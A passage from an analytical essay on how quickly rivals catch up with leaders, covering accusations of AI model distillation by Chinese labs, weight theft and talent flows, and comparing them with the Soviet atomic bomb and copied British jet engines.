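The activity OpenAI saw peaked eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, too late to have helped with that model as announced. It could have helped with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October. Sixteen thousand prompts is far fewer than Anthropic's millions, but the s1 experiment greatly improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 examples of written-out reasoning.

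### The advisory of September 2026

The broadest accusation comes from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, issued on 8 September 2026. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

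The agencies also call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because the scale shows how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it contributed compared with their own research and training. In their summary, the agencies assert that distillation makes development "significantly" faster and cheaper, without saying by how much.

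Some details are hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3. If so, most of the list doesn't help explain how DeepSeek came close to o1 in four months. The skills the agencies list for DeepSeek include legal work, writing and agent tasks, but not mathematics or programming contests, where R1 did best.

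The agencies have a stronger point about cost, because DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out what it would have cost to produce the distilled data. A follower's reported costs can therefore make its methods look more efficient than they are.

They also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software. Using the tool this way speeds up a company's engineers without teaching its model anything, and blocking distillation would not necessarily stop it.

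### The replies from China

On 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issued *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It was the Chinese government's first direct reply to the accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

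The first of these arguments leaves out Anthropic's published account, although the evidence behind that account is private. The short interval proves little either way, since a company that starts copying within a day of a release can also follow quickly. The claim about American companies is true of at least one, Thinking Machines Lab. Asia Times reports that the start-up used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model, and based the model's design largely on DeepSeek-V3.

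Thinking Machines did this openly, with a model whose weights Moonshot had released. SCSP considers authorization the key distinction and is concerned with companies that use deception to get around a developer's restrictions. That distinction matters for law and policy but does not affect the replication lag, because a model learns as much from outputs obtained with permission as from those obtained without it.

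After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called distillation "a common practice" and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026). The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press.

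### How much compute distillation saves

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which is roughly what several Chinese developers face. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Epoch's writer put together three pieces of evidence, all of which he called patchy:

- Qwen models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Such different results suggest that the saving depends heavily on the test.
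- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it can't account for more than a sixfold saving.
- OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled, probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People comparing answers still preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

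The three cases use different measures, and a reduction in tokens or parameters doesn't imply an equal reduction in compute. Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would train as though it had 40%. The reduction could be much larger for a follower that wanted only one narrow skill.

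This saving only helps a developer reach a level that another developer has already reached. A leading developer can also reduce the saving by keeping its best model for internal use or selected customers.

### Why reinforcement learning limits the gain

Developers use distilled data mainly as worked examples, which they show a model after it has learned to predict text so that it begins to reason or use tools sensibly. Reinforcement learning comes next. It strengthens or weakens the model's own attempts at each problem, so another model's answers can't replace them. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply to Anthropic's February accusations, that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

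Lambert also estimates that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150–400 billion tokens. The worked examples for Olmo 3, which he helped to build, came to 20 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion are needed to distil R1. Moonshot and MiniMax therefore had enough data to improve their models meaningfully. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model, and were probably the work of a small team.

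Lambert writes that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and that finding out which outputs help is a research problem in itself. He adds, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the best teacher is often a smaller and less famous model. Followers may therefore get much of the benefit from open-weight models, which no American company can cut off. He expects distillation from the leaders to help most when a follower enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and has no good examples of its own.

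Even if reinforcement learning limits what a follower can copy, a leading model can still help indirectly at that stage by writing problems or grading answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, and that companies distilling its models sometimes wanted tens of thousands of new tasks. Lambert doubts that this had much effect, because the numbers were small and AI graders are unreliable.

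Days before Anthropic's accusations, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that distillation was probably behind "a large portion" of open models' ability to keep up, although he expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. In his reply to Anthropic, he no longer considered it crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training and doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect as a time gap.

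### What would happen if it stopped

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese laboratories "massively". Western laboratories pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese laboratories could do the same. Chinese laboratories use other models instead because they are cheaper and less trouble. A developer can also do without both experts and other models by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training it on the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already learned to reason without worked examples.

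Beren works at Zyphra, which distils other models, so he knows the technique first-hand and has an interest in defending it. He also concedes that the alternatives are slower or more expensive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. All but one of the six companies in the advisory, Alibaba, are independent developers.

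A complete cut-off is unlikely in any case. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Skills that American models refuse to demonstrate provide a rough check on these predictions. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, and open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in hacking, compared with about four months on Epoch's general index. The difference could mean that distillation shortens the lag by two or three months, but it may well have other causes. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, which nobody blocks.

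### Kimi K3 and the timing of China's gains

The two views conflict most directly over Kimi K3. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI later repeated the claim and called the amount of Fable 5 data "significant". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

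Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so Lambert thinks distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. The agencies could still be right that Moonshot collected and used the data, since a developer can add a short stage of training late in a project. But five weeks of access to Fable 5 is much less likely to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. Moonshot had more time to use older Claude and GPT models, which the agencies also accuse it of distilling.

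Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* quotes Moonshot as saying that changes to the model's design, together with better training methods and data, made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability. Lambert concludes from the model's quality that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Neither Lambert nor Bakker had access to Moonshot's training data, and the better data Moonshot cites could include distilled data.

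The longer record also fits poorly with the claim that distillation is the core of China's progress. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns the agencies describe, or just as they began, and the gap grew again while the campaigns continued. But Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't separate China's own engineering gains from those due to copying.

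### Theft of trade secrets and weights

Distillation gives a follower samples of a model's output. Stolen documents can show it how a developer built its systems, and stolen weights give it the model itself.

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. While still employed at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

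The verdict established that Ding took the files and meant to use them. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had built a working system with them, so the case provides little evidence of how much time such a theft saves. It does show that a theft can go unnoticed for a long time, since Google did not discover the copying until December 2023, about 19 months after it began. The files would have been of limited use to a company without a very large number of chips.

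Stolen weights would save far more time, because whoever has them can run the model at once. In a similar case in March 2023, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, which put anyone with suitable hardware about that far behind Meta.

Stealing a model gives a temporary advantage, because open-weight models have recently matched leading closed ones within about four to eight months on most measures. A thief who took a newly released model would therefore stay ahead of open-weight models for roughly that long, or somewhat longer if the theft came before the release.

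*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, sets out how developers could prevent the theft of model weights. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and his colleagues thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level. A year later, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, designed to stop most criminals and corporate spies but not state programmes that target the company specifically.

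These two assessments predate the models of 2026, and they describe vulnerability to theft, not how often it occurs. A state that had stolen weights would have strong reasons to conceal the theft.

### Know-how that moves with people

People can take unwritten knowledge with them, as the laser builders of the 1970s did. In AI, some of this knowledge spreads without anyone changing jobs. Lambert writes that researchers in Silicon Valley chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets, and that this is accepted. Chinese laboratories, he says, share ideas more openly and build on one another's published work. If he is right, an insight may reach a nearby rival well before anyone publishes it, which would help to explain why the leading American laboratories often reach the same capability at about the same time.

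Hiring moves know-how both to and from the leading developers. Epoch AI notes that researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer with far less compute, but that many others leave universities and smaller companies for the leaders. The leaders can pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch suspects that the pay gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

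Some researchers who train abroad return to China, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. But DeepSeek's success did not depend on staff trained abroad. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, many for only a year.

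Counting people in this way can miss the influence of a few, since one engineer who has run a very large training project might matter more than 50 who have only read about it. Time at an American university also differs from a job at OpenAI, because universities rarely train frontier models. The figures do show that China can train most of the staff a laboratory like DeepSeek needs, so tighter limits on student visas or hiring would probably not have stopped it.

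Meta's recent hiring is a rough test of how much a company with ample compute can gain by recruiting experienced people. In the summer of 2025 it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals for a new laboratory, offering some of the largest pay packages in the industry. A year later, Lambert compared the leading developers' best models and ranked Meta's sixth, behind Moonshot's and Z.ai's, though both companies had far less money. Meta might have been further behind without the new staff, and a year may be too short for a new team to show what it can do. The Chinese companies may also have an advantage in knowing how to work with few chips. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand advanced chips to use.

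## Nuclear weapons: how long others took after 1945

AI developers keep secret most of the evidence on how much each of these routes matters. The atomic bomb is an older case that is better documented, because governments have opened many of their files and participants have described what they did. In the two decades after the United States first tested a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting atoms, four more countries tested one. All five also tested a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off a far more powerful one.

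The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, gives approximate dates for each programme:

| Country | Programme began | First fission test | Years from start | Years from Hiroshima | First two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | – | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | 1955 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 7 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 15 | 1968 |
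| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 19 | 1967 |

The Soviet Union first tested something like the American thermonuclear design in November 1955, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. MacKenzie puts the first Soviet thermonuclear test in 1953, but according to the review, that device used a different principle.

France took almost four times as long as the Soviet Union to get the bomb after Hiroshima, but only a year longer if France's time is counted from the start of its own programme. For most of the decade after Hiroshima, France did not try to build a bomb, because the idea had political opponents there and many people thought only a superpower could do it. Britain's test in 1952 weakened that belief, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb two years later.

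Start dates are uncertain too. The Soviet Union had a small project from 1942, and counting from then gives seven years instead of four. Countries also differed in how hard they tried. Stalin told his scientists to spare no expense, while in Britain other parts of the state held on to skilled staff sought for the bomb project. China lost its Soviet advisers in 1960, about halfway through its project. For these reasons, MacKenzie warns against judging how hard the task is from how long it took.

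### What the Soviet Union knew before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists already believed that a bomb might work. By 1941, two of them, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated that it would need kilograms of material, not tons, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). That October, a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report with a similar conclusion and an estimate that the work would take a few years. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

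American secrecy was also a clue that the bomb project existed. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and rightly concluded that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

Stalin ordered a feasibility study that September, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it, but the project stayed small. By May 1945 Soviet intelligence knew a great deal about the American bomb, yet Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority.

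The bombing taught Soviet scientists little, so the Chicago physicists who called the bomb's feasibility its greatest secret were only partly right. But the bombing did convince Soviet political leaders that the weapon worked and was more destructive than they had expected. GPT-3 had a similar effect at DeepMind, where it helped researchers win support for an approach they already believed in. Stalin also had a motive that DeepMind lacked, which was fear that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. It is therefore impossible to say how much of his sudden urgency came from learning that the bomb worked and how much from feeling threatened by it.

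### What the Smyth Report and the spies supplied

The US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, it described the basic physics and the main laboratories and production sites. Smyth warned in the preface that secrecy had made him leave out many interesting developments. The report contained little about the plutonium bomb. It also left out how to purify and machine plutonium, which Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, counts among the project's real secrets.

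The report was most useful for showing which approaches had succeeded. It disclosed that the Americans had produced two usable materials, uranium 235 and plutonium, so a follower could safely concentrate on one. The Soviet Union put plutonium first. It also worked on uranium enrichment but had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. A Russian translation of the report was widely available in the Soviet Union, according to Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy.

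Spies filled many of the gaps. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, mentions a batch of about 3,000 pages that Kurchatov was reviewing in September 1944 and about 10,000 pages in the secret police's safes after the war. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He reported properties of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no plutonium. In June 1945 he sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the design because they were under pressure to be quick.

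The description didn't spare Khariton's team much work, because they couldn't be sure it was reliable and had to check everything. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments. Soviet secrecy also limited how widely the information could help. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let them do the work themselves, according to a summary of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

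Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without espionage, but more slowly. A commonly cited estimate is that espionage saved them one to two years. If so, their four-year programme would otherwise have taken five or six.

The hydrogen bomb gives a rough idea of how quickly the Soviet Union could catch up with less help. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas that turned out to be wrong, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. According to Physics Today, the physicist Hans Bethe told the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed, as the American one had. His colleague Edward Teller disagreed. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage weapon three years after the United States did. By then it had experienced designers and a nuclear industry, which it had lacked in 1945.

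### How uranium and reactors set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. It had never seriously prospected for the metal, and the Americans had secured the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. Khariton helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits were discovered in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946.

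By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, including roughly 200,000 in Eastern Europe. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, and a much larger one for producing plutonium started in June 1948. Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems closed the production reactor for about a year. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, 32 months after the experimental reactor started. The Americans took 31 months to go from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test.

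The Soviet Union therefore took as long as the United States over this stage, even though it had a description of the finished bomb. It was a poorer country that had just lost some 27 million people, so without espionage it might have taken longer. But however much design information it had, it could not test a bomb until it had enough plutonium.

### Why American forecasts were wrong

Most American forecasters expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, give these examples:

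| Forecaster | When | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American project | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
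| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The CIA repeated its estimate five days before the test. The Chicago physicists' 1945 forecast of two to five years did include the right date.

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and that building the plants had been harder than the physics. He was right about what would slow the Soviet Union down, but he underestimated how far Stalin would put the bomb ahead of everything else, and he seems not to have considered what spies might have passed on. Uranium also proved fairly common once governments had a reason to look for it.

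The CIA's analysts made the same mistake about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys even when a source at a German chemical works reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of a purified metal used in uranium production. That was enough to process far more uranium than the analysts thought the Soviet Union had.

One of their calculations came close. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just started a small reactor, added the time the Americans had needed from that point, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The reactor had in fact been running since December 1946. From that date, the same calculation would have given July 1949, a month before the test. But the analysts treated January 1950 as the worst case and preferred 1953, because they believed the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

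Gordin adds that forecasters seldom specified what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean the time until a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. Many people who gave that figure in 1945 were still giving it in 1948.

### MacKenzie and Spinardi on tacit knowledge

In 1995 MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge. Every new programme therefore had to rediscover some of what earlier ones had learned. If nobody designed or built a bomb for about two generations, they thought, the skill could die out, and people would have to reinvent the weapon even if they had all the documents.

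Their first evidence was the history of Los Alamos. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models were approximations, and that they relied on judgement gained from working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Dennis reports that an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become a good designer, and that the United States had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War.

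Their third body of evidence was the spread of the bomb to other countries, including Britain. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Britain still took five years to build a bomb. In 1944 its planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for all atomic research, but by 1952 they employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The scientists often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. They also changed the design for safety reasons, so the British bomb was not the copy they had planned.

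Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

### Objections to their argument

Nearly all these programmes had to produce nuclear material while they designed the weapon, so their total length doesn't show how long the design took, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. The exception is Livermore, a second American laboratory that opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and to existing stocks of material. Its first two tests failed badly, but it had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a design that worked. The failures are therefore weak evidence that a careful copyist would also have failed for lack of tacit knowledge.

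The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, but some should have failed if designers needed skills that only veterans of an earlier programme had. MacKenzie and Spinardi could answer that each country had redeveloped these skills through years of preparatory experiments. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that newcomers can at least produce a credible design on paper.

The missing knowledge might also have been ordinary engineering knowledge, already available in books outside physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt this but admit that historians had not studied the question closely. Designers may also have had a motive to stress personal judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need for judgement was an argument against one. However, the few who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered.

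Tacit knowledge seems to have mattered less for the hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years to get from its first fission test to its first two-stage test. The Soviet Union took six, Britain five, China three and France eight. American designers had seriously doubted whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, while designers in the other countries knew that it was.

Later builders could also buy equipment that the first programmes had to invent, and could hire people with experience in civilian nuclear power. Iraq tried this from the mid-1970s with plenty of money, but had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which made fissile material harder to get, so this case doesn't separate the effect of skill from that of material either. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more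 expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. His view fits the evidence better than a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument does.

### How much each factor contributed

Learning that the bomb worked mainly affected when countries began serious work on their own. The Soviet Union started a crash programme almost four years after it first had evidence that a bomb was feasible, and France waited until Britain had succeeded. Nobody can say how much longer either would have waited otherwise.

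Once a government had committed to building a weapon, producing the fissile material usually took the most labour and money. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors, many times the staff of Los Alamos. Espionage saved the Soviet Union perhaps one or two years, partly by showing which approaches to skip. The share of time spent acquiring tacit knowledge is the least certain, because engineers needed it to run reactors and handle plutonium as well as to design the weapon. Some of the time spent on producing material was therefore spent learning how to do it.

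### How far compute resembles fissile material

If material was the main constraint on the bomb, compute is the obvious counterpart in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Chips are hard to make, a model's ability depends heavily on how much compute went into it, and officials can track physical objects more easily than ideas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips and nuclear material can both be counted, have civilian and military uses, and come from a few suppliers.

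The comparison works best for a developer training its own frontier model. It fails for someone who wants to use an existing model, because a copy needs only enough chips to run it, whereas every new bomb needs its own fissile material. The Soviet Union needed hundreds of thousands of miners and builders to copy the Nagasaki bomb, while people can simply download Kimi K3.

A shortage of compute also limits an AI developer less than a shortage of plutonium limits a country. Physics sets a minimum on the material for a bomb, so a country with half the plutonium it needs can't build one. A developer with half the compute can still train a useful, weaker model, or wait for costs to fall, as Meta did before training OPT-175B. Distillation can also reduce the compute needed several-fold.

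Chips would be harder to inspect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. Inspectors who found a chip could tell little about its purpose, since the same chips can train a model to write software and to attack it. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), civil and military programmes are sharply distinct for nuclear technology but not for AI.

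AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further, arguing that AI has no input that governments can keep from others as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. But it also notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Advanced chips may be easier to withhold than uranium was, because a country that cannot buy them has to learn how to make them. Groves's near-monopoly on uranium covered only the deposits known in 1945, and the Soviet Union got around it by finding and mining more.

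## Jet engines and combat aircraft: copying with and without help

Countries that copied the atomic bomb spent much of the time it took producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Jet engines contain nothing as scarce. In the 1940s the Soviet Union bought some British engines and had its own copies in service about three years later. In 1975 China bought a British engine along with the right to make it, the machines and some training, but took nearly three decades to get its own copies into service.

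### The Nene and the MiG-15

Rolls-Royce first ran its Nene engine in October 1944, less than six months after starting the design, and no jet engine of the time was more powerful. After the war, Soviet factories were copying two German engines that wore out quickly because Germany had been short of the metals for heat-resistant alloys. In spring 1946, Moscow ordered Nenes and a smaller Rolls-Royce engine, the Derwent. The British government wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and agreed in return for a promise not to use the engines for military purposes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Air Ministry did not object because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any buyer. A minister later told Parliament that Britain had sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents, though MAPS Air Museum's *Klimov VK-1F* (2024) gives 40 Nenes.

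Smithsonian Magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West* recounts that Soviet engineers promptly put the British engines into prototypes of the MiG-15 fighter. The first prototype flew on 30 December 1947, and a Soviet copy of the Derwent first ran the next day. The copy of the Nene, called the RD-45, was ready by the time the fighter went into mass production. The MiG-15 entered service in 1949 and outclassed straight-winged jets in the Korean War.

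With working engines in hand, the aircraft's designers could test it without waiting for the copy. The engines also gave Soviet engineers a proven design to measure, and they soon had metric drawings and an analysis of the materials. But they could not learn from the engines how to make the alloy, which had to resist creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. For the Derwent, Soviet metallurgists found a substitute that matched the British alloy's other high-temperature properties but did not resist creep. The first Derwent copies also burned fuel unevenly, which cracked their combustion chambers. The Nene copy had problems with its metals too. These faults did not delay the Soviet Union for long, probably because the engine was fairly simple and the country already had a large aircraft industry.

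The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber took about as long. Three B-29s landed intact in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Tupolev's engineers could see the shape and position of every part in the captured bombers, but they had to rework much of the structure because Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses. They also used a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one.

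### China's three decades with the Spey

In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China blueprints and equipment for early jet engines, and China built a Soviet engine developed from the Nene under licence. This help stopped in 1960, before China had trained enough engineers to make more than modest improvements. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes what happened when China turned to Britain.

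In 1975 an engine factory in Xi'an agreed to produce the Rolls-Royce Spey under licence. The Spey, which powered Britain's Phantom fighters, was ageing but still a generation ahead of anything China could make. The factory bought lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from kits of British parts. The Chinese side believed it could copy the engine after taking a few apart.

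Rolls-Royce sent advisers to Xi'an, but the factory did not let them see its production lines. Chinese engineers went to the advisers' hotels to ask them questions. The baffled advisers pointed out that a factory masters an engine by producing it in quantity, which the Chinese side had chosen not to do.

By the mid-1990s the factory had made little progress, and China began to cooperate more closely with Rolls-Royce. A joint venture started making turbine parts in 1996, and in 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China 90 reconditioned Speys. China certified its own version, the WS-9, in 2003. Cheung and his colleagues date regular production to the late 2000s, while *Powering Proliferation* puts it in 2013. The work was originally expected to take about ten years.

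Part of this delay came from politics and low funding rather than the difficulty of the engine. China's leaders gave nuclear weapons and missiles priority in the 1960s and 1970s, the Cultural Revolution disrupted the industry, and military budgets then fell sharply. China's spending on one earlier engine over 20 years was about 5% of what a comparable Western programme would have cost. A better-funded effort that built more engines would probably have finished sooner.

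### The WS-10 and what a sample leaves out

China got more help with its next engine. In the 1990s Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter, supplied whole assembly lines and sent engineers to advise in Chinese factories. Chinese engineers reverse-engineered the Su-27's technology and based the WS-10 engine on it. At one point, Chinese engines in the copied fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with 400 hours for the Russian original. China increased its purchases of Russian AL-31F engines from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011.

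A sample does not show an engineer how precisely each part has to be made. Measuring a turbine blade does not reveal how far the next one can differ before the engine fails. A deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can make an engine stall, according to the Washington Post article *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* by the military-technology researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli. Mauro Gilli gave other examples in Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, such as impurities in the casting of blades and small variations in the width of their cooling holes. Chemical analysis can identify the metals in a blade, but not everything the maker did to keep impurities out.

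Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese companies still had to import the most complex machine tools for engine parts from countries such as Germany and Japan. Stolen documents alone had evidently left questions open, because Chinese intelligence also looked for people with experience. One officer, Xu Yanjun, sought out experts at Western aerospace companies to get manufacturing data and to have them talk to Chinese engineers.

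### Gilli and Gilli's argument

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that cases like these reflect a general change. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that a rising country could copy the leader's weapons cheaply, and that globalization and hacking had made this easier still. Gilli and Gilli argue the opposite, in five steps:

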